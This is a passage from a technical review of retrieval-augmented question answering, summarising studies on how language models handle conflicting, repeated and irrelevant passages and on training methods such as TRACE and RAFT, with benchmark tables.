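Only the first two rows add a source, but repeating the first user's table shifted the models' preferences almost five times as much as naming a second user without repeating the text. Most of the apparent deference to a majority is therefore a response to repeated words. Telling the models that repetition should not influence them reduced the effect, but usually did not restore their original preferences. The models had to choose an option immediately, and letting them reason in writing first might have reduced the effect.

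Models can also miss correct answers when more passages support one answer than another. Wang and colleagues tested this with 200 questions that each had two valid answers, using one document to support one answer and one to three documents to support the other. Llama 3.3 70B received all the documents in one prompt, and its accuracy fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, even though every document was accurate.

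### Benchmarks of conflicting evidence

Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions with an average of 9.2 search results each. Experts found no conflict among the results for 161 questions, compatible but different answers for 115, conflicting opinions or research for 115, outdated information for 62 and misinformation for five. Each type calls for a different response. For example, a model should give the latest figure when an older one is out of date, but summarise both sides of a dispute neutrally.

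With an ordinary prompt, models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba responded appropriately to between 59.4% and 68.3% of the questions. When the prompt named the type of conflict, the range rose to 87.6–90.6%. The gain was largest for conflicting opinions, where Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning went from 36.2% to 87.9%. The models could evidently write a suitable answer when given the type of conflict. Identifying the type was harder, and the best model did so correctly only 65.3% of the time.

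Each of the 500 questions in RAMDocs, the dataset from Wang and colleagues, has one to three valid answers, with uneven support among the documents. Up to two other documents give false answers, and up to two more are irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 scored 32.6%, GPT-4o mini 25.0% and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 20.6%.

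The benchmark in *ConflictRAG* (2026) includes 375 questions into which GPT-4o inserted factual, temporal or opinion conflicts. The paper warns that the inserted text may have artificial features. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests long answers drawn from contradictory business documents. Its method, which contrasts the sources while the model writes, came first in 28 of 30 settings across this benchmark and other datasets.

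### Reading separately, then checking

Models may lose answers when they read contradictory passages together, so a system can read the passages separately first and then compare the answers. Wang and colleagues assign each document to its own copy of the model. Another copy summarises the answers, and the first copies may revise theirs after seeing the summary, for up to three rounds. On RAMDocs, this method scored 1.8 to 5.8 points higher than the single prompt. It helped much more on questions with one right answer and contradictory documents, where Qwen2.5's score rose from 38.5% to 57.7%.

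Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA*, apply the same principle to questions with many answers, such as who worked at both the Curtis Institute of Music and the Juilliard School. Their system reads 200 passages one at a time and collects every name that might qualify. For each name, it checks whether the name belongs to a person and whether that person worked at each school, retrieving one more passage per school. It keeps only the names that pass every check.

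The table gives results on QAMPARI, a set of such questions. Precision is the percentage of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the percentage of the valid answers that it finds.

| Reader | How it reads | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | One prompt | 26.6 | 37.8 | 28.1 |
| | Separately | 10.2 | 69.5 | 16.3 |
| | Separately, then checks | 31.4 | 60.2 | 36.3 |
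| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | One prompt | 32.8 | 37.2 | 33.6 |
| | Separately | 27.8 | 66.5 | 35.4 |
| | Separately, then checks | 37.2 | 58.9 | 40.7 |
| T5, fine-tuned | Fusion-in-Decoder | 36.6 | 28.3 | 30.2 |
| | Separately | 12.9 | 32.5 | 16.7 |
| | Separately, then checks | 26.1 | 28.8 | 24.9 |

Reading passages separately finds most of the correct answers but also many false ones, and the checks remove far more of the false answers than of the correct ones. Splitting the question into parts helped more than adding a second passage. Without the extra passages, F1 for the smaller Llama fell by 3.1 points on questions that usually need two passages per answer and by 1.6 on simple questions. Without the specific factual questions, it fell by 18 to 24 points on the two-passage questions and by 8.7 on the simple ones. Precision is probably higher than measured. Of 100 answers counted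 as false that Chen and colleagues examined, 62 were not false, often because the dataset lacked a valid answer or expected a different level of detail.

The T5 rows are especially relevant because both readers were fine-tuned on the dataset. The reader that combines passages has nearly three times the precision of the one that reads them separately, with slightly lower recall. This is partly because a system that pools the answers from 200 passages also pools their mistakes. But a gap remained after the checks, so training a reader to combine passages may also have made it better at rejecting weak candidates.

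### What training changes

Training on several passages changes what a model relies on, but the evidence doesn't show that models learn to weigh the passages carefully. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, studied versions of Fusion-in-Decoder trained to read between 1 and 100 passages at once. They replaced the right answer with a wrong one in every passage, then checked whether the model still gave the original answer, which it could only get from memory. The table shows the percentage of responses matching either answer that gave the original one.

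| Passages in training | Passages at test time | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1 | 34.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

The first two rows use the same number of test passages, so the difference comes from training, apart from some variation in which questions each model could answer. The likely reason is that a single training passage often lacks the answer. On Natural Questions, the single passage contained the answer only 48.5% of the time, while the set of 100 contained it 88.7% of the time. Single-context training therefore often rewards a model for ignoring the passage, as in the Oberoi example that pairs the Jakarta hotel with the answer "Delhi".

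A model can rely on passages without weighing them against each other. Chen and colleagues next changed the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it. On Natural Questions, the 100-passage model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%, so it seems to have favored remembered answers when the passages were evenly split. A few passages also had much more influence than the rest. When only the three passages that received the most attention kept the original answer, the model gave it 69% of the time and the substitute 12%. About 17 passages on average had contained the original answer before the change, so the model usually gave the minority answer.

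Qualifications also had little effect on the model's answers. When Chen and colleagues changed statements such as "won" to "did not win" wherever the answer appeared, the model still gave the same answer 71% of the time with 100 passages and 75% of the time with one. When passages conflicted, its confidence in the right answer fell in only about half of the cases, regardless of how many passages the researchers had altered.

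This older reader relied on its memory and a few favoured passages, while the newer models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured repeated information. The readers that Liao and colleagues fine-tuned came to depend on passage order. Multi-context training does not rule out any of these tendencies, because each often produces the right answer.

Training on targeted examples can reduce the effect of repetition on a model's answers. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 so that its answer probabilities with a repeated table matched those of the original model without the repetition. A second term in the loss kept its other preferences stable. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 78% to 79% on source types absent from the training data.

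A broader approach is to teach a model to explain its judgements. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four models to assess each document, name the type of conflict, and then answer or refuse. On 736 test questions, the F1 score for refusing when the evidence was insufficient rose from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83. Two of the models were also trained on almost the same examples without the written judgements, and with a short prompt this worked less well on every measure. But recall of the single right answer improved in only 7 of 12 comparisons, which is close to chance, so the training improved decisions about when to answer more reliably than the choice between conflicting answers. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), fine-tuning a model to explain before answering also gained only about 2 points over showing it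 a few examples (54.7 EM against 52.6).

### TRACE

The most ambitious training method here is TRACE, from Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*. It teaches a model to use correct passages and to fall back on its memory when they are wrong. To make training examples, the target model debates each question with a stronger critic, while a third model decides when to stop. Huang and colleagues extract the right and wrong answers that come up and train on both. In simplified form, the loss is

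−log p(right answer) − λ log(1 − p(wrong answer)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty for wrong answers. A further term discourages the model from stopping halfway through an answer. The debate takes place only during data preparation, so it adds no cost at test time.

The tests cover five retrieval conditions, with up to five passages per question. The table gives exact-match scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. "Fine-tuning" means ordinary training on correct answers, and Knowledgeable-R1 is a rival method based on reinforcement learning. The first two rows average three groups of questions.

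| Passages | Dataset | No passages | Ordinary prompt | Fine-tuning | Knowledgeable-R1 | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | ConFiQA | 28.0 | 68.8 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 89.6 |
| Wrong | ConFiQA | 28.0 | 10.9 | 22.6 | 36.9 | 41.4 |
| Contradictory | ConFiQA | 29.7 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 90.6 |
| Irrelevant | ExplainPE | 64.5 | 62.2 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 69.1 |
| Partly relevant | HotpotQA | 20.9 | 20.4 | 30.1 | 31.5 | 29.3 |
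| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.5 | 22.5 | 32.2 | 37.5 | 37.4 |
| | MuSiQue | 4.4 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 12.4 |

Huang and colleagues also compared TRACE with another reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, and two methods that need no training, Astute-RAG and CK-PlUG. On Qwen2.5, TRACE beat all three in every condition.

TRACE does as well with contradictory passages as it does when every passage is correct. Memory can't explain much of this, because before fine-tuning the model could answer fewer than a third of the questions without passages. The model may have learned to judge which claim is more plausible, or to spot the passages that were altered for ConFiQA. Only the first skill would be useful on real search results.

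Better weighing of the passages explains only part of the gain. TRACE averages 65.5 across correct and wrong passages, compared with 62.8 without the debates and 61.4 without the term that prevents unfinished answers, such as "First" for "First Lady of the United States". All versions read the same number of passages, so the experiment doesn't test whether five are better than one.

TRACE gives only one answer even when the evidence is balanced. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that the response should include both the passage's answer and the model's own, with an explicit setting for how much to trust the passages.

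The skill TRACE teaches doesn't carry over well to multi-hop questions. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, TRACE scored 31.2 on HotpotQA, below both ordinary fine-tuning (33.6) and Knowledgeable-R1 (37.1). Huang and colleagues suggest that these questions depend more on finding and linking the right evidence than on resisting a false claim.

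## How irrelevant passages lower accuracy

Most distractors contradict nothing. The passage about the Jakarta hotel is true; it just has no bearing on the Oberoi family. Such passages still lower accuracy, and it is easy to put the whole loss down to "noise". But going from the top passage to the top ten changes four things at once:

- the number of separate passages
- the total length of the prompt
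- how closely the distractors resemble an answer, because a retriever selects text that matches the question
- where the gold passage stands, since it may end up in the middle.

Irrelevant passages can lower accuracy in different ways, and each would need a different remedy. For example, shortening the passages doesn't correct one that names the wrong city, and a better re-ranker doesn't help when the model makes little use of the middle of its prompt.

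In 2023, Freda Shi, Xinyun Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to mathematical word problems, and language models solved fewer of them. One sentence adds so little length that length is unlikely to explain the drop. In *Lost in the Middle*, from the same year, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models did best when the relevant text was near the start or end of the prompt and worst when it was in the middle. Accuracy also fell as the prompt grew, but longer prompts also held more distractors, so that result could not separate the effect of length from the effect of distractors.

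### More passages in a prompt of the same length

*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) holds the input length constant and uses the 2,417 answerable validation questions from MuSiQue. One question asks for the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics. Answering it requires three paragraphs, which state that the Games were in St. Louis, that St. Louis is in Missouri, and that Missouri averages 75°F in summer.

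The researchers reduced each question's 20 paragraphs to sets of 15, 10 and 8, and to a set with only the two to four gold paragraphs. To make up for the removed distractors, they lengthened the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from their Wikipedia pages, so every version had the same number of tokens and the gold information stayed in roughly the same place.

The tests covered a small and a large version each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2, none of them fine-tuned for the task. Cutting the number of paragraphs raised F1 by 5% to 10% for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, though the effect was weaker in the small versions. Qwen2 scored about the same at every count, and marginally better with 8 or 10 paragraphs. All the models, including Qwen2, scored much higher when given only the gold paragraphs, so the extra text lowered their scores however many paragraphs it was divided into.

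Levy and colleagues conclude that reading many documents is a separate difficulty from reading a long prompt. But when they used random Wikipedia paragraphs as the distractors, the large models improved as the number of paragraphs rose. This would not be expected if the number of documents alone lowered accuracy.

A better reading is that the design controls for length and position but not for how closely the other text resembles the question. In the main test, padding replaced paragraphs that had been chosen to look relevant to the question. Resemblance could also explain the gain from adding random paragraphs. If the total length stayed fixed in that test too, the random paragraphs replaced padding, some of which came from the same pages as the gold paragraphs and resembled the question more than a random paragraph does.

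### Measuring how distracting a passage is

"Irrelevant" covers everything from a football report to a passage about the right person's brother. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, put a number on the difference. They give the model one question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. Then

distracting effect = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage).

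Suppose the question is when Abraham Lincoln was born and the passage gives the birthday of his son Robert. If the model assigns NO-RESPONSE a probability of 0.3, the distracting effect is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Measuring this takes little compute because the model only has to process the prompt. However, a model may ignore the instruction and answer from memory, which raises the passage's score even though the passage did not mislead the model. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare passages for the same question.

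To check that the distracting effect predicts real errors, the researchers put one distractor next to the gold passage and averaged the scores over both orders. Hard distractors here have a distracting effect above 0.8, and weak ones have one below 0.2. The scores are the percentage of model responses to Natural Questions that contain an accepted answer.

| Model | Gold passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
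|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 |

Across these models and two others, a hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points. Every prompt in the last two columns has two passages, so the number of passages can't explain the gap between those columns. Larger models lose less, but a model with 70 billion parameters still loses 5.9 points.

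When asked which film has the song "On the Road Again", the 3-billion-parameter Falcon 3 answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though it had a gold passage naming *Honeysuckle Rose*. It took the answer from a distractor passage that called it a popular misconception. The older reader models that Chen and colleagues studied ignored negation in much the same way.

By this measure, the higher a retriever ranked an irrelevant passage, the more distracting it was on average, and adding a re-ranker made the top-ranked irrelevant passages more distracting still. A passage that both ranking models rank highly tends to look relevant to the reader model too. So the irrelevant passages included at a small k are the most harmful, and a better retriever doesn't necessarily make the irrelevant passages it still returns less harmful.

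A distractor can mislead a model even when everything in it is true. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu et al., 2026) used passages that are true of a slightly different case, such as California's minimum wage in January 2016 when the question is about January 2015. It tested six openly available models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model could already answer from memory. Given only the passage about the other case, the models switched to its wrong answer 29.3% of the time. When the gold passage was also present, they did so only 0.9% of the time, but passages that made a false claim about the right case still misled them 21.0% of the time.

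That 0.9% is probably too optimistic for ordinary retrieval, because memory and the gold passage both supported the right answer. In a separate test, the models correctly judged 62.4% of the passages to be about another case, but they still answered 20.3% of those questions wrongly when they had no gold passage.

### Fine-tuning on hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues also used their measure to choose training data. They fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. The passages were the retriever's top five, the re-ranker's top five, or a "hard" set. Half of the hard prompts had one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones available, and the other half had five distractors. The table gives accuracy on new Natural Questions items.

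| Model | Training passages | No relevant passage in the test prompt | Relevant passage in the test prompt | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | No fine-tuning | 15.2 | 51.4 | 37.9 |
| | Retriever's top five | 13.3 | 57.1 | 40.7 |
| | Re-ranker's top five | 11.5 | 56.5 | 39.7 |
| | Hard | 21.4 | 55.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | No fine-tuning | 12.8 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
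| | Retriever's top five | 21.0 | 62.4 | 46.9 |
| | Re-ranker's top five | 19.9 | 63.2 | 47.0 |
| | Hard | 32.0 | 59.8 | 49.4 |

Hard training gives the best overall score for both models. On three other datasets, it gained up to 7.6 points over the best alternative, though the larger model did slightly worse on one of them. On Natural Questions, all of the improvement comes from prompts with no relevant passage, where the model must ignore the passages and answer from memory. When a relevant passage is present, hard training does slightly worse than ordinary training.

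The comparison also varies both the difficulty of the distractors and the share of prompts that contain a relevant passage. The scores imply that this share was about 63% across the test prompts. A third of those prompts followed the hard recipe, which has a share of 50%, so the share for the other two recipes must be about 69%. If the training sets were similar, hard training gave the model far more practice at answering without a relevant passage (50% of prompts against about 31%), and some of the gain may come from that practice rather than from harder distractors.

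### Why random passages seemed to help

A year before *The Distracting Effect*, some of the same researchers had published a result that appears to contradict it. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, found that adding random passages could make a model more accurate. Here are their scores for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 10,000 Natural Questions items, with the gold passage always right next to the question:

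| Passages added to the gold passage | Related distractors | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |

The two papers agree that a single related distractor can lower scores substantially. Here, the first one lowers the score by 13.6 points, and the next three lower it by only 4.9 more. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025), a single distractor lowered scores on MuSiQue's two-step questions by more than 26%, and on questions with three or four steps by about 14%.

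The findings conflict only on random passages. In the table, one random passage lowers accuracy by 8 points, but fourteen raise it by 2. With four random passages, another model, MPT, improved its score from 21.5 to 29.3. Random passages also helped when added to real search results. Llama 2 scored 18.7 with four retrieved passages and 25.3 when fifteen random ones were added. Even strings of random words raised scores.

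Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that a model's attention can become too concentrated, a condition called entropy collapse, and that random text spreads it out again. The entropy of the attention scores is higher when attention is spread more evenly, and they measured a threefold increase with random passages. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that the spreading caused the better answers, and they did not consider the question settled.

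The reported gain from adding irrelevant passages may be an artifact of the prompt and the output limit. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens and told the model to write "NO-RES" if no passage contained the answer, and the output was cut off after 15 tokens. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the gain under these conditions and found that many wrong answers were refusals or sentences cut off before the answer. In the most extreme case, Llama 3 scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone because 73.6% of its outputs were placeholders, such as a blank line to be filled in.

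A follow-up test used each model's proper chat format, removed the "NO-RES" instruction, and raised the token limit from five to 100. The table compares the prompts, again with the gold passage next to the question.

| Model | Original prompt, gold only | Original prompt, 14 random passages | Revised prompt, gold only | Revised prompt, 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
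| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised prompt, adding fourteen random passages lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. The apparent benefit of random passages came mostly from the original prompt, which made the models perform worse when they had only the gold passage. The two papers' results are therefore consistent, with related distractors lowering accuracy a lot and random passages lowering it a little.

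Qwen2.5 still gained 2.2 points from random passages with a different revised prompt that let the model say it was unsure. Mazuryk and colleagues tested their new prompts only with a guaranteed gold passage, so the gain with real search results might persist under those prompts.

### Length and position

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that length alone lowers accuracy more than the small effect of random passages would suggest. In its strictest test, up to 30,000 extra tokens separated the evidence from the question, but a mask prevented the model from attending to them, so they could not distract it. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% for both Llama 3 and Mistral.

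*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes what masking experiments measure. On a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, accuracy was 96% to 99% when the model could read the filler and 48% to 54% when a mask hid it. Masking leaves a large gap in the token numbering that never occurs in training, so at least part of the accuracy loss comes from the mask itself.

For a small Qwen2.5 model, adding 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered the score on exam questions from 59.1% to 57.5%, while adding the same length of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. This is a strong objection to treating blank space as harmless filler when testing the effect of length. Added length can still lower accuracy, since the neutral text also reduced the score by 1.6 points.

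Position can matter more than either. In Cuconasu and colleagues' tests with 18 related distractors, Llama 2 scored 37.8 when the gold passage was next to the question, 23.5 when it came first and 18.0 when it was in the middle. The flawed prompt may have exaggerated these gaps. Iratni and colleagues found much smaller differences on MuSiQue, with 63.6 F1 when the gold passages were at the end, 62.1 at the beginning and 61.3 in the middle, but their prompts had only five passages, which left little room for position to vary.

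Comparisons between a reader given one passage and a reader given twenty should therefore control the position of the gold passage. With five passages, position probably matters less than the choice of distractors.

### Competition for attention

One proposed mechanism follows from the fact that attention weights add up to 1: whatever goes to a distractor is unavailable to the gold passage. If one gold token has a match score δ higher than each of n other tokens, its weight is

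1 ÷ (1 + n × e^−δ).

With invented values of δ = 10 and n = 1,000, the gold token gets 96% of the attention. With 10,000 other tokens, it gets 69%. If ten of the original 1,000 are close matches, with δ = 2, its weight falls to 42%. Ten close matches therefore reduce the gold token's weight more than 9,000 extra poor matches do, which is roughly the pattern in the experiments.

Cuconasu and colleagues show one wrong answer for which Llama 2 attended more to a distractor than to the gold passage, but a single example can't establish that this caused the error. Akimoto and colleagues tested the role of attention more directly by changing how sharply a reader model's attention was focused, which recovered some of its lost accuracy.

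In the most detailed test, *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put short sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measured how each changed the model's raw score for "Berlin", before conversion to a probability. Stating the answer raised the score by 4.8. "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, presumably because it shows what kind of answer to give. "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3.

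The irrelevant sentence about computers made Berlin a less likely answer mainly by weakening the question's contribution to the prediction. The model's internal information about Germany stayed essentially intact. At the last position, where the model predicts the answer, certain attention heads (units within each layer that each compute their own attention weights) moved some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. These heads also added content related to computers, but that content did little to lower Berlin's probability directly.

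To test this, Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten such heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added context at that position. They chose the heads once, on simple factual prompts, and used the same ones on four harder tasks. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average, and 48.5% on HotpotQA with irrelevant paragraphs added.

Replacing the model's entire internal state at the last position with the state from a clean prompt recovered 97.6%. This is useful only for diagnosis, because anyone who has the clean prompt could use that prompt instead.

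This evidence is causal, but it comes from four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions or read retrieved passages. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning on several passages changes these heads. The method also doesn't detect irrelevant text by itself, since someone has to mark which part of the prompt is context.

### Ten passages, then blank answers

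Accuracy can also fall even when the passages don't mislead the model. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CompactDS, a collection of 1.9 billion passages of up to 256 words from websites, textbooks, papers and forums. The researchers tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on five sets of exam questions, using passages retrieved from this collection. Its average score was 48.3 without passages, 54.1 with three and 55.1 with ten.

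Beyond ten passages, accuracy levels off, and on two of the five sets, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH (competition problems), it falls significantly. Lyu and colleagues found that the model had begun to return blank outputs on these two sets. As with the random passages, the scores alone would have suggested the wrong cause, in this case that distractors derail the written reasoning both sets require. The other three sets are multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, which may be why the model did not return blanks on them.

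Moving the best passages to the start and end of a 100-passage prompt did not help, so the main problem was probably not that the model made too little use of passages in the middle.

Those 100 passages still contained useful text. When the researchers used the correct answers to pick the three most helpful passages, the average on the multiple-choice sets rose from 63.0 to 71.2. No real system can choose this way, but the result shows how much accuracy better selection could add without a longer prompt. Accuracy can also rise and then fall as passages are added in models built for long prompts, where hard distractors are a more likely cause.

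### How much distraction remains in 2026 models

In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models to separate the effect of the added documents' similarity in topic from the effect of their length. They used 270 questions about long reports, manuals and papers, and surrounded each source document with two or four others of 10 to 40 pages each, either on a similar topic or random. The random documents were the similar-topic documents from other questions, so both groups had similar length and style. A language model judged whether the answers were correct.

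| Documents in the prompt | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Source and 2 random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Source and 2 similar | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Source and 4 random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Source and 4 similar | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

Adding four random documents roughly triples the length of the prompt and lowers gpt-5-mini's accuracy by 1.5 points, while adding four similar documents lowers it by 5.6. The difference between similar and random documents is statistically significant for gpt-5-mini when both sizes are combined (p = 0.016), but not clear for the other two models. Gemini's accuracy hardly changes with either kind. Luo and colleagues ran each test only once, and the similar documents were slightly longer, so differences of a point or two mean little.

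Harder distractors still lower accuracy sharply. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tests questions whose answers change over time. GPT-5.4-mini, set to reason at length, scored 70.8% with only the gold documents. Its score fell to 64.6% with outdated documents, 55.6% with a mixture of natural distractors, and between 34.0% and 43.1% with distractors designed to mislead.

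Reasoning before answering may not protect a model from irrelevant text. It seemed to protect models from the noisy prompts in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*. But when *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics questions with an added red herring, those that reason by default lost as much accuracy as those with no reasoning mode. The results may differ because a red herring inside an exam question looks like part of the problem, whereas a stray passage is easier to ignore.

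None of these results directly measure the strongest models of late 2026. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to screen their questions, but didn't test either model. When Tao and colleagues tested three recent models on multi-hop questions, removing some of the unimportant text changed their average accuracy by at most half a point. This suggests that ordinary surplus text may no longer affect such models much, but the test didn't remove the passages most likely to be mistaken for an answer.

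## Training models to ignore irrelevant passages, and removing them before reading

Even recent models sometimes mistake a close distractor for evidence. A developer can either train the reader to ignore such passages or remove them before it sees the prompt. Results from Amiraz and colleagues, who fine-tuned on hard distractors, and from the TRACE method suggest that training helps. But what a reader learns depends on how often its training prompts contain the answer and on what else they contain.

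### RAFT's two kinds of training example

Zhang and colleagues designed RAFT for models that will answer questions about a known set of documents, such as a company's files. They compare this to an open-book exam for which the student has studied the book. Write Q for the question, D* for the gold document or documents, D₁ to Dₖ for the distractors, and A* for an answer with written reasoning. A share P of the training examples has the form

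Q + D* + D₁ + … + Dₖ → A*

and the rest have the form

Q + D₁ + … + Dₖ → A*

For the Oberoi question, an example of the second form would contain only passages like the one about the Jakarta hotel, and the model would still have to answer "Delhi". Zhang and colleagues do this to make the model memorise some answers. That makes sense if users will later ask about the same documents, but much less sense if the documents will be new. The two formulas also share a target, so examples of the second form may train the model to quote a document it can't see.

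GPT-4 wrote the reasoning for most of the datasets. It received the question, the documents and the correct answer, and had to explain the answer with word-for-word quotes.

The tests used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on prompts that each contained one gold document and four distractors. PubMedQA contains yes-or-no questions about medical research, and the HuggingFace questions require a working line of code. The scores are percentages.

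| Model | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, with documents | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.4 |
| Fine-tuned on questions and answers only, tested with documents | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 |
| RAFT without reasoning | 68.3 | 25.6 | 59.1 |
| RAFT | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5, untuned, with documents | 71.6 | 41.5 | 29.1 |

Llama 2 scored 0.03% on HotpotQA, which can't be a fair measure of how well it reads. Zhang and colleagues say that its style of answering didn't match the expected answers, so most of RAFT's 35-point lead over this untuned model could come from learning the format. The comparison between RAFT with and without reasoning is easier to trust, because both versions learned from documents. Reasoning added 9.7 points on HotpotQA (25.62 to 35.28) and 14.9 on HuggingFace, but lowered the score by 1.6 points on Torch Hub, another set of coding questions. GPT-3.5 still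 scored higher than RAFT on HotpotQA, without any fine-tuning.

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. One HotpotQA question asks which screenwriter with credits for *Evolution* co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. The film is *The Family Man*, and one passage names its writers and stars. RAFT's model correctly answers David Weissman, whose name it found in a list of his credits, but it wrongly reasons that Cage and Leoni starred in *Evolution*.

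Zhang and colleagues also varied P on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The best value was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset, so there is no general rule for how many prompts should lack the gold document.

When tested with the retriever's top three documents, models trained only on gold documents often did worse than models whose training included distractors. The best results came from training prompts with four documents in total for Natural Questions, three for TriviaQA and two for HotpotQA, all fewer than the five in the standard recipe.

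For questions with one gold document, gold-only training is single-context training without distractors. This result may therefore support either multi-context training or simply including distractors in training. A fairer baseline would be a single-context model that sometimes receives a distractor.

### Training on good and bad passages in separate prompts

Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing “Implicit” Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, trained models of this kind. Each prompt contained either gold text or distracting text, never both. Prompts had one passage on four of the five datasets and at least two on the fifth, MuSiQue. As a distracting passage, they chose the one from the retriever's top ten that shared the fewest words with the answer.

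They fine-tuned five models on about 3,000 questions per dataset, with distracting text in 0%, 20% or 50% of the prompts. The table shows scores for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MuSiQue and AmbigQA, a version of Natural Questions with the ambiguities removed. The score is the percentage of words in the accepted answer that appear in the response.

| Distracting prompts in training | AmbigQA, gold text | AmbigQA, distracting text | MuSiQue, gold text | MuSiQue, distracting text |
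|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 81.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 | 10.6 |
| 0% | 80.0 | 15.9 | 46.8 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 77.2 | 43.3 | 55.0 | 16.4 |
| 50% | 76.8 | 43.1 | 52.3 | 14.7 |

On AmbigQA, gold-only training taught the model to rely on whatever text it was given, and its score on distracting text fell from 41.2 to 15.9. Replacing a fifth of the gold prompts with distracting ones brought the score back to 43.3, only slightly above the untuned model's. Most of the 27-point gain from mixing therefore just recovers what gold-only training lost. Mixing lowered the score on gold text by only about 3 points, which could be chance with 200 test questions.

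Scores on MuSiQue stay low with distracting text, but ignoring that text could raise them only slightly. A copy of the model fine-tuned and tested without any passages scored only 18.8, because it did not learn most of the answers in training.

Shen and colleagues conclude that a model trained only on final answers, with no relevance labels, can learn when to trust its passages. This conclusion is reasonable for prompts whose passages are all relevant or all irrelevant. But the tests don't show whether the model can pick out one gold passage from nine distractors, which is what a multi-context reader has to do.

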